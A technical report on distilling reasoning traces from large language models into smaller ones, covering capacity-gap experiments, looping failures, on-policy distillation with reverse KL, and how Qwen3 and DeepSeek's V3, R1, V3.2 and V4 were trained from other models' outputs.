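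*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated this experiment and added each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had lowered the score. The original comparison therefore mostly showed which data did less damage to models that could already solve many of the problems. That comparison also kept only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed one of the main advantages of a stronger teacher.

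Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were more than 30 points ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute all its correct solutions. When the teachers differed in size, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and the smallest students learned better from the weaker teacher on eight of these. When the teachers differed in trace length, this happened on only two of ten tasks. If one teacher was much better at a task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's. Most of this advantage came from having more correct solutions, not from better reasoning in each one. The tests were small and mostly run once, so the task counts are approximate.

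DeepSeek's 1.5B student also shows that small models can learn from long traces under the right conditions. It was trained on about 100 times as many examples as the students of Li, Yue and colleagues, and it started from a mathematics model. Boizard and colleagues found that long traces improved even a 0.5B student's open-ended mathematics. A developer with a few thousand examples and a student below 3B has good reason to try shorter solutions or a mix of short and long ones, and should always compare the result with the student before fine-tuning.

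### Choosing the starting model

The starting model can matter more than any choice about the traces. Ye and colleagues trained two 32B chat models with the same architecture on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH-500, while the older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% and 60.4%. The models differed mainly in their pre-training data, which was better for Qwen2.5, particularly in mathematics and code. Ye and colleagues conclude that a small trace set teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. If so, 817 examples were enough because the model had already seen far more mathematics in pre-training.

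The results for small students fit this explanation. Li, Yue and colleagues found that a 1.5B mathematics model lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. Small base models had more trouble with long traces than small instruction-tuned ones did. But an instruction-tuned model also starts with more ability that it can lose, as the falling scores in Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments show.

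### How distilled students fail

The most visible failure is repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. At low temperature, where tokens are chosen with little randomness, DeepSeek's 1.5B student looped in 76% of its responses and its 32B student in 37%.

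In one of these responses, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair twelve letters into six words, with each word's letters in alphabetical order. It counted the pairings correctly, then kept deriving that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated that statement endlessly. QwQ-32B made progress when it continued the same text from just before the final loop. In another response, the student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times.

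Pipis and colleagues explain the first kind of loop with a simple model. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and repeats something easy with probability p. If a student can't tell the situations apart, SFT trains it to give the easy repetition probability p but each of the n correct steps only (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the student gives the repetition a probability of 0.30 and each correct step 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the student would therefore always repeat, even though the teacher would always take the correct step. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely.

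Sampling with more randomness breaks most loops but does not correct the student's probabilities. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. DeepSeek found more repetition with greedy decoding and used a temperature of 0.6 in its evaluations. Li, Yue and colleagues tested their students with greedy decoding and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. Looping may therefore cause some of the harm they attribute to long traces.

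A looping model usually reaches its token limit before it gives an answer, so the attempt counts as wrong. Long reasoning can also reach the limit without a loop. When Muennighoff and colleagues told s1 to use up to 512 steps, its responses to 12 of the 30 AIME questions exceeded the context window. Some evaluations get an answer anyway. Muennighoff and colleagues could stop the reasoning at about 30,000 tokens and make the model give its best guess, while Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely answer from LIMO responses that ended in repetition. Users who don't do something similar may see more failures than they would expect from the published scores.

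Another weakness is that gains in mathematics may not extend to other subjects. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, on MATH-500 by 83.9% to 78.3%, but it lost to Claude on GPQA Diamond by 33.8% to 65.0% and on LiveCodeBench by 16.9% to 38.9%.

In their study of science questions, Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen chat model on about 462,000 of R1's mathematics traces. Its GPQA score rose from 35.3% to 39.5%, but its score on LabBench, which tests biology research skills, fell from 32.4% to 30.2%. A Llama model's scores rose on both tests. The researchers then gave the Qwen model, without fine-tuning it, relevant facts taken from R1's traces on the test questions. It scored 47.2% on GPQA and 41.4% on LabBench, higher than any of their fine-tuned students scored without the facts.

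Recalling the right facts was therefore a major obstacle. Training on mathematics helped to some extent, since the fine-tuned Qwen model's traces contained facts that improved the original model's answers. Yet when asked directly, the original model could recall these facts about as well as the fine-tuned one. Mathematics traces seem to make a student better at recalling facts it has already learned while solving a problem, but they can't supply scientific knowledge it lacks.

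### Small distilled models after R1

DeepSeek repeated the procedure in May 2025 with an updated teacher, R1-0528. It trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on the new traces and released the student as DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. According to DeepSeek's model card, the student scored 86.0% on AIME 2024, above the original R1 and ten points above Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B, which had also learned from larger models. On GPQA Diamond, the student scored 61.1%, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 62.0%. With a better teacher and a better base model, DeepSeek's 8B student surpassed its 70B student from four months earlier in competition mathematics, but without a matching gain in science.

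Distilling the long traces of strong reasoning models has become the main way to give small models reasoning ability, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026). Models trained this way still struggle with hard science problems. Li, Liu and colleagues collected 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini, two smaller reasoning models from 2025, answered correctly with a large reasoning budget but not with a small one. Their Qwen student, trained on about 970,000 mathematics and science traces from R1, answered 21.1% of them, up from 14.0% before training. OpenR1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek's work, answered 26.4%. The selection favours OpenAI's models, since it includes only questions that at least one of them had solved.

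## Having the student write and the teacher score

DeepSeek's six small models learned only from text that other models had written. For its small Qwen3 models, Alibaba's Qwen team added a second phase, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text itself. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) outlines the whole procedure, which Qwen calls strong-to-weak distillation.

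### Qwen3's two phases

Qwen trained its two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, with a long pipeline of SFT and RL that also merged the thinking and non-thinking modes. The other six Qwen3 models were students. Five have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion but uses about 3 billion for each token.

The first phase was off-policy. The teachers answered prompts in both modes, and the students learned to imitate the responses. This gave the students basic reasoning skills and the ability to switch modes.

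In the second phase, the student wrote its own response to a prompt in one of the two modes. The teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, then computed its own next-token probabilities at each position in that response. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The report says that this step minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between student and teacher, but it does not give the exact formula, the number of prompts, or which of the two teachers each student had. Most public implementations use a form called reverse KL, which Qwen may or may not have used.

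### Scoring one token

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. Let p(v) be the student's probability for token v at some position and q(v) the teacher's. The two directions are:

Forward KL = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

Reverse KL = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Ordinary off-policy distillation minimises forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which uses the student's probability as the weight, summed over all positions in a response and averaged over responses the student writes.

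Suppose a student working on the counting problem has just written "That makes 25." It might continue with "So" and give 25 as the answer, or with "Wait" and notice the double counting. In this invented example, all other continuations count as one token:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Reward if the student writes it | Contribution to reverse KL | Contribution to forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
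| "So" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 1.15 | −0.12 |
| "Wait" | 0.10 | 0.55 | +1.70 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The teacher gives "So" a probability of 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, so the reward is log 0.05 − log 0.5 = −2.303, and training makes "So" less likely. Most of the reverse KL comes from the token the student overuses, while most of the forward KL comes from the token it underuses.

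The student writes only one token at each position. Averaged over the tokens it could choose, the reward is 0.5 × (−2.30) + 0.1 × 1.70 = −0.98, the negative of the reverse KL. A developer can therefore score only the tokens the student wrote and still get the right value on average. Thinking Machines implements this by changing one line of an existing RL program. The student generates responses as in RL, the teacher computes its probabilities for them in a single pass, and the difference in log-probability replaces the usual reward.

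Comparing the full vocabulary at each position gives a less noisy signal but takes far more memory. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, so a response of 10,000 tokens involves about 1.5 billion probabilities per model. A compromise is to compare only the k most probable tokens. According to Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, forward KL then uses the teacher's top tokens and reverse KL uses the student's. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that scoring just the sampled token worked about as well as using the top 4, 16 or 64 tokens, while using only the top token was clearly worse.

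Most implementations also reward each token only for its own match with the teacher, not for its effect on later tokens. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) shows that this shortcut does not minimise the exact reverse KL of the whole response, but makes training much less noisy. If a response becomes ten times as long, the upper bound on the variance of the update grows 100-fold with the shortcut and 10,000-fold without it.

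The reward does not depend on whether the final answer is correct. Thinking Machines shows a student treating a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without considering that the ice melts. The teacher assigns low probability to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, so those tokens are penalised. The wrong final answer gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from the preceding text.

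### Why the student's own text helps

A student trained only on a teacher's text has to continue from its own text at inference, and its small deviations compound over a long trace. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one the teacher would never write, more than 99% of the student's 5,000-token traces will contain at least one such token.

On-policy distillation also trains the student on what to write after its own mistakes. If the student has made an arithmetic error or started to repeat itself, the teacher can give a higher probability to a token that begins a correction. This works only if the teacher can recover from such text, which it cannot always do.

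The method also requires more access to the teacher than SFT does. The developer needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, so a service that returns only finished text isn't enough. If the teacher's weights are openly available, anyone with the hardware to run it can compute these probabilities.

The two models also need the same vocabulary, as all the Qwen3 models have, or they may split the same text into different tokens. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the student writes the marker that opens the reasoning, `<think>`, as "<", "think" and ">", while the teacher's vocabulary splits the word "think" in the middle. The teacher then gives the student's first token a low probability even though both models would produce the same marker. Excluding such tokens from the scoring raised the average result on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4 to 40.7.

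### Qwen's comparison with reinforcement learning

Qwen tested the second phase on an 8B student that had already completed off-policy distillation. From this one checkpoint, it trained one copy by RL and another by on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and code prompts. The figures in brackets are pass@64:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
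|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not given |
| Then RL | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results on every benchmark and used a tenth of the GPU hours. As in DeepSeek's comparison of RL with distillation, both copies started from the same weights, but the GPU hours don't include the compute needed to train the teacher.

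Qwen also concludes from the pass@64 scores that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, while RL did not. The scores are weak evidence for a general difference between the methods, because each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 questions, and the increases from 90.0 to 93.3 and from 83.3 to 86.7 each amount to one extra question.

The report also claims that strong-to-weak distillation takes only a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage pipeline used for the largest models. That pipeline includes SFT stages and a final round of RL on general tasks, whereas the table covers only RL on mathematics and code. Qwen gives no GPU hours for running all four stages on a small model, so the published figures support only the narrower comparison in the table.

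The finished Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, while DeepSeek's much larger 32B student scored 72.6%. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.3%, compared with 28.9% for DeepSeek's 1.5B student. The Qwen3 students also started from newer base models, pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, so on-policy distillation accounts for only part of these differences.

### Replication and wider use

Thinking Machines repeated the procedure in October 2025. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on traces for 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts project, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation on roughly 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%.

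Thinking Machines extended the trend from its SFT runs and estimates that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation would take one-ninth of the compute if the SFT traces already exist and about one-thirtieth if the developer has to generate them. Nobody ran the larger SFT experiment, so these ratios depend on the trend continuing.

The compute figures assume Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better. Qwen had already distilled that model from larger ones. The replication therefore confirms that the method takes little compute, but it doesn't test the transfer from a large model to a small one.

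Another Thinking Machines experiment suggests why the method needs so little compute. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on mathematics for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Even training on 5,120 responses to a single calculus problem brought the student close to the teacher's level. Thinking Machines argues that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which distillation only has to copy. That search still has to be done once, to train the teacher.

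Qwen used the two phases again for models that process images and video as well as text. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen distilled the language part of these models on text alone and then trained the models further by RL. Qwen says the distillation also improved reasoning about images, but the report's description of this step includes no before-and-after scores.

DeepSeek has since used on-policy distillation to combine models instead of shrinking one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using SFT and then RL to train separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. A single student then learned from all of them. Unlike Qwen, DeepSeek states that it minimised reverse KL.

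### When a better teacher does not help

A teacher with higher scores can still fail to improve a student. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student with two different teachers: JustRL-1.5B, which is the same student after further RL, and DeepSeek's 7B student, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The 1.5B student made up more than 80% of the difference between its score and the teacher's when it learned from JustRL-1.5B, but it did not improve at all when it learned from the 7B model.

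The researchers then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When its teacher was the original 1.5B model, it lost everything it had gained from RL. When its teacher was the 7B model, it fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation evidently copies how a teacher continues a text, whether or not that leads to better answers. Since DeepSeek had trained its 1.5B and 7B models on the same data, the 7B model may have had little new to teach. A 7B teacher with additional RL did produce large gains.

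A student may also be too different from its teacher to learn from the scores. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from Qwen3-4B after SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. Some of the benefit may come from the extra data, but the result supports Qwen's choice to do off-policy training first.

Fu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 28.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, and skipped the off-policy phase. The teacher, OpenThinker3-7B, was the same model after SFT on reasoning traces and averaged 56.0. Standard on-policy distillation raised the student's average only to 36.4. Comparing the student and teacher over the teacher's most probable tokens raised it to 41.7, still far below what SFT had achieved from the same starting point.

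Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain mathematically why a poor match is so hard to correct. If the student writes a token that it had given probability p, one small update changes that probability by an amount proportional to:

|reward| × p(1 − p)²

The exact value lies between one and two times this expression. For "So" in the example above, the expression is 2.30 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.29. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the reward for writing it would rise to 6.3, but the expression would be 0.006. The student would also write "Wait" only once in 1,000 attempts, so it would rarely receive that reward. SFT avoids the problem because the teacher's text contains the missing token.

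Updates at different positions also interfere with one another because they change the same weights. Zhang and colleagues found that a token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its reward when they updated a single position, but only about half the time in ordinary training.

### Long and repetitive responses

On-policy distillation should help to reduce repetition, but it can also cause it. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop while the teacher also gives the repeated tokens high probabilities. Once a text has repeated itself several times, another repetition is the most predictable continuation, so the teacher's scores do not penalise it.

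Zhang and colleagues call this pattern spurious agreement and trace one case to the token that ends a response. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended its text with a marker to which the teacher gave a probability about 6 billion times lower than the student did. The resulting penalty suppressed this marker but didn't teach the student to stop the way the teacher does. With further training, the student's responses became repetitive and far too long. Zhang and colleagues address this by switching to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in coding.

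The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful as a response grows longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Many of these long responses had probably gone wrong beyond repair by then, so the decline may be less steep for typical responses.

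Still, training had a similar limit on response length. Runs that capped responses at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs with caps of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable. The mathematics traces in DeepSeek's dataset average about 6,100 tokens, so many responses from reasoning models would exceed the caps that worked best.

The choice of problems matters too. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 students only on competition problems they currently failed. Accuracy on hard problems fell in all eight configurations even though the KL divergence kept decreasing, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the student is getting better at the task. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training wasn't concentrated on failures.

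### Rewarding what the teacher learned

The standard reward can also favour a wrong token. Suppose the teacher gives such a token a probability of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.001. The reward is log 0.01 − log 0.001 = +2.30, so training makes the token more likely, even though both models give it a low probability.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the student's probability in this formula with that of the teacher's base model. If the base model gave the mistaken word a probability of 0.1, the new reward would be log 0.01 − log 0.1 = −2.30. This reward measures only what the teacher learned after pre-training. The method subtracts from both the new reward and the standard one their respective averages at that position, then applies the new reward only where the two results have the same sign. Without this condition, the student could keep changing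 after it had matched the teacher.

Heo and colleagues compared their method with standard on-policy distillation and with ExOPD, a method from *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) that amplifies the difference between the teacher and its base model. These are the average scores for three of the students:

| Student and task | Before | Standard | ExOPD | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking, mathematics | 34.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
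| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking, mathematics | 59.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking, mathematics | 46.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking, mathematics | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B, thinking, mathematics | 60.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B, thinking, code | 55.2 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 49.5 |

Standard on-policy distillation greatly improved the Qwen students' mathematics in non-thinking mode, where they had been weak, but slightly lowered their scores in thinking mode. The decline doesn't contradict Qwen's own results, because those students had already been through Qwen's distillation. But it means that a second round of distillation can harm a model that already reasons well.

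The delta method gave the best mathematics average in every case, but it took 24–28% more training time for the Qwen students and needs the teacher's base model as well as the teacher. It also did not prevent all the damage, since Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model, lost coding ability under all three methods.

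## Feeding reasoning outputs into a developer's next model

Developers also use reasoning outputs to train their own next models. DeepSeek was doing this by December 2024, when it released V3, a chat model with 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that an internal R1 model supplied reasoning data for V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used V3 to polish and judge some of R1's training data, so each model seems to have contributed to the other's training.

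### How V3 and R1 could train each other

The apparent circle comes from using the same names for several models. V3-Base is the base model, and V3 is the chat model DeepSeek trained from it with SFT and RL. R1 also starts from V3-Base, so it shares the chat model's architecture and pre-training but none of its later training. Short descriptions can obscure this distinction. For example, Raschka writes in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that R1 used DeepSeek V3 as its base model.

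The R1 that helped train V3 was an internal model from the R1 series, different from the one DeepSeek released. It existed before V3 was finished, and the finished V3 then helped with the data for the released R1. DeepSeek doesn't say which base model the internal R1 started from, or how it relates to R1-Zero and the checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Kind | Starting weights | Source of its reasoning data |
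|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Base model | None | Ordinary web pages and e-books |
| Internal R1 | Reasoning model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| V3 (December 2024) | Chat model | V3-Base | Expert models that had learned from the internal R1 |
| R1-Zero | Reasoning model | V3-Base | Its own attempts during RL |
| Dev1 | Internal checkpoint | V3-Base | R1-Zero's traces, after polishing by V3 |
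| Dev2 | Internal checkpoint | Dev1 | Its own attempts during RL |
| Dev3 | Internal checkpoint | V3-Base | Dev2's traces, with V3 judging some of them |
| R1 (January 2025) | Reasoning model | Dev3 | Its own attempts during RL |

Every row except the internal R1 is documented. The large round of SFT started again from V3-Base, so Dev2's reasoning reached R1 only as text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, also notes this restart. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately put synthetic data into V3-Base, although some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

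DeepSeek also used V3's judgments to train a helpfulness reward model for R1's last round of RL, using 66,000 pairs of responses. V3 compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in average score. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two responses, V3 scored 87.0, about the same as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time.

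This last round produced most of R1's gain on the chat benchmark ArenaHard, and V3's preferences probably account for part of it. But DeepSeek had V3 compare the responses using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the benchmark may overstate how much more helpful R1 became.

V3's predecessor, V2.5, probably also wrote some of the text in R1's 800,000 training examples. DeepSeek reused V3 data for R1's general tasks. In that data, V2.5 had written the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators had checked them.

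### How R1's reasoning reached V3

DeepSeek wanted V3 to have some of R1's accuracy while giving short, clear answers. Responses from its internal R1 model were accurate but too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. DeepSeek therefore first trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, code or general reasoning, instead of training V3 directly on R1's responses.

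The expert began with SFT on two examples for each problem. One paired the problem with its original response, in the conventional style. The other began with a system prompt asking for reflection and verification, followed by the problem and R1's response.

For the counting problem in the first section, the original response might be "15 + 10 − 5 = 20", while R1's response would first reach 25 and then correct the double counting. Without the system prompt, the expert would be trained on two very different targets for the same input. The prompt lets the expert learn both styles and when to use each.

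DeepSeek then trained the expert with RL, sampling varied responses at high temperature. Some combined features of both styles. On the counting problem, a blended answer might be "15 + 10 = 25, but 5 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 20," which includes the check but leaves out the false start. After several hundred steps, the expert had learned to use R1's patterns even without the system prompt.

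Finally, DeepSeek had the experts generate responses and used rejection sampling to select V3's SFT data from them. V3 therefore learned R1's habits from the experts' responses, which were shorter than R1's. The full dataset, including general tasks, had 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on it for two passes, then ran a final round of RL. DeepSeek does not say how many of the examples involved reasoning, how many experts it trained or how it rewarded them for brevity, so others could reproduce only the outline of the method.

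DeepSeek reports 5,000 GPU hours for V3's post-training, out of 2.788 million for the whole model. These figures exclude earlier research. The 5,000 hours probably also exclude the training of the internal R1, since DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, R1 and their data. V3's post-training took little compute partly because another model had already done the compute-intensive search for good reasoning.

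### What the R1 data changed

To measure the effect of this data, DeepSeek ran an experiment on V2.5. It trained one version on short chains of thought and another on data from the expert models:

| Benchmark | Measure | Short chains of thought | Data from the experts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | 31.1% | 37.4% | +6.3 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Average response length | 718 | 783 | +9% |
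| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 74.6% | 83.2% | +8.6 points |
| MATH-500 | Average response length | 769 | 1,510 | +96% |

The report doesn't give a unit for length, but it is presumably tokens. On MATH-500, the model solved 43 more of the 500 problems, but its responses were nearly twice as long. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 6.3 points with responses only 65 tokens longer on average. How much length R1's habits add evidently depends on the task, and the experts had not removed all of the extra length in mathematics. DeepSeek says it chose the distillation settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length, but it doesn't give them.

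This is the most direct published evidence that the R1 data helped a DeepSeek chat model. However, DeepSeek doesn't say whether the two datasets were the same size or covered the same problems, so they may have differed in more than response style. The two benchmarks also test mathematics and code, where DeepSeek focused the distillation. DeepSeek expected the method to help with other kinds of reasoning but left that for later work.

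V3 scored 90.2% on MATH-500 and 39.2% on AIME 2024. The next-best chat model in DeepSeek's comparison, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 80.0% and 23.3%. DeepSeek credits distillation from R1 for this lead. But V3 also had a new base model with far more parameters than V2.5, and DeepSeek published no version of V3 trained without the R1 data, so how much distillation contributed is unknown.

### From V3-0324 to V4

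DeepSeek's later reports describe a similar method, but the teachers are now specialists built from the same base model as the student. The table shows what DeepSeek has disclosed about each model:

| Model | Date | Disclosed source of reasoning ability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | RL | RL documented, use of R1's traces not documented |
| V3.1-Terminus | 2025 | Specialist models | Inferred from documented statements |
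| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | Specialist models, then RL | Documented |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Specialist models, then RL | Documented |
| V4 | April 2026 | Specialist models scoring the student's text | Documented |

V3-0324 was an update to the V3 chat model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) mentions it only in connection with a technique that stabilises RL. V3-0324 therefore went through RL, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek trained it on traces from the released R1. That is plausible, given how DeepSeek made the first V3.

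The evidence for V3.1 is less direct. DeepSeek first released V3.1, a hybrid model, in August 2025, and V3.1-Terminus was its last version. DeepSeek built the experimental V3.2-Exp on V3.1-Terminus by adding an attention mechanism that needs less compute for long texts, and released it on 29 September 2025, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek says it used an identical post-training strategy for both models, and it describes V3.2-Exp's post-training as specialist distillation followed by RL. V3.1-Terminus was therefore probably distilled from specialists too, though an identical strategy need not mean identical data.

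DeepSeek (2025) announced the official V3.2 on 1 December. To make it, the company trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. (In agentic tasks, a model takes a series of actions, often with tools such as a search engine.) The framework also covered writing and general questions. Each specialist started from the same V3.2 base checkpoint and went through large-scale RL in its own area.

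The specialists then generated the training data for the final model. DeepSeek used different models to write the long reasoning traces and the direct responses. According to DeepSeek, models trained on this data performed slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. The company gives no scores with this claim, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was or whether it closed equally in every area.

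DeepSeek used the V3 experts to turn R1's long traces into shorter answers, whereas it used the V3.2 specialists to develop each skill separately before combining them all in one model. Because the teachers and the student share a base model, the student needs no extra capacity to represent what any one teacher has learned, but it does have to learn all the skills at once.

DeepSeek says it also reused its V3 method more directly, in a cold start that combined reasoning and tool use in the same traces. It then ran RL on agentic tasks, using more than 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts. For an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data and added the dataset and reward method from another of its models, DeepSeekMath-V2, to improve mathematical proofs.

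By V3.2, post-training used much more compute relative to pre-training. V3's 5,000 GPU hours of post-training were about 0.2% of its pre-training compute, while DeepSeek puts V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. Distillation was still part of the process, but it no longer kept post-training compute low.

V4, which DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, keeps the specialists but changes how the final model learns from them. In V3.2, DeepSeek had followed the distillation with one round of RL on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together. *DeepSeek-V4* documents that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists completely replaced this mixed RL. The loss is:

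L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(student ‖ specialist i)

KL is the reverse KL divergence from the previous section, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives to specialist i. The formula sums over all the specialists, but DeepSeek says the student learns selectively from the one that suits the task. On a mathematics problem, for example, the student should become more like the mathematics specialist.

DeepSeek says it compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because scoring single tokens often makes training unstable. Li, Zuo and colleagues had found that scoring single tokens was enough, but their students were much smaller and usually learned from one teacher at a time.

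The two reports also differ on mixed RL. For V3.2, DeepSeek said mixed RL balanced performance across areas and avoided the forgetting that can occur when a model trains on one area after another. For V4, DeepSeek says mixed RL often reduces performance and that distillation avoids this. It gives no figures for the later claim, so the change is better evidence of DeepSeek's current preference than of how much performance improved.

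Each V4 specialist began with SFT on what DeepSeek calls high-quality, domain-specific data, but the company doesn't say who or what wrote it. In V4's model card, DeepSeek (2026) says its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically" and that a small portion may draw on user input, but it doesn't name any model that generated them.

The card also lists V4's model dependencies as "N/A". That probably refers to models whose weights V4 builds on, so it doesn't rule out training on another model's text. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of V4's web data, but it also added agentic data late in pre-training and didn't say where that data came from. V3.2 or R1 may have written some of V4's training data, but no published document confirms this.

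### Qwen's use of QwQ-32B

Alibaba's Qwen team reused the outputs of older models at an earlier stage than DeepSeek did. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen2.5 models and their mathematics and coding versions generated trillions of tokens of pre-training text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. These were not reasoning models. The team first used reasoning traces at the start of post-training, when QwQ-32B generated the cold-start examples for the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, the larger of which has about seven times as many parameters as QwQ-32B.

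Qwen first filtered the problems, which covered mathematics, code, logic and science. Each had a verified answer or a set of tests. Qwen used a chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to find and remove problems that were hard to check, such as those with several sub-questions. To keep the student from learning to guess, it also removed every problem that the chat model could solve without a chain of thought. For example, if the chat model answered 20 to the counting problem straight away, Qwen would leave that problem out.

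QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining problem. When all of its responses to a problem failed, human annotators assessed them, which could reveal correct answers that the automatic check had missed. For problems with at least one correct response, Qwen removed any response that:

- gave a wrong final answer
- contained a lot of repetition
- clearly guessed without adequate reasoning
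- reasoned towards one thing in the trace and wrote another in the summary
- mixed languages or changed style inappropriately
- looked too similar to a problem in the validation set

Most of these filters have counterparts in DeepSeek's work. The filters for guesswork and mismatched summaries go further, because they can reject a response whose final answer is correct. They are also harder to apply reliably. Yeadon and colleagues showed that language models are poor at finding faulty steps in solutions with correct answers, and Qwen doesn't say whether people, programs or models applied these two filters.

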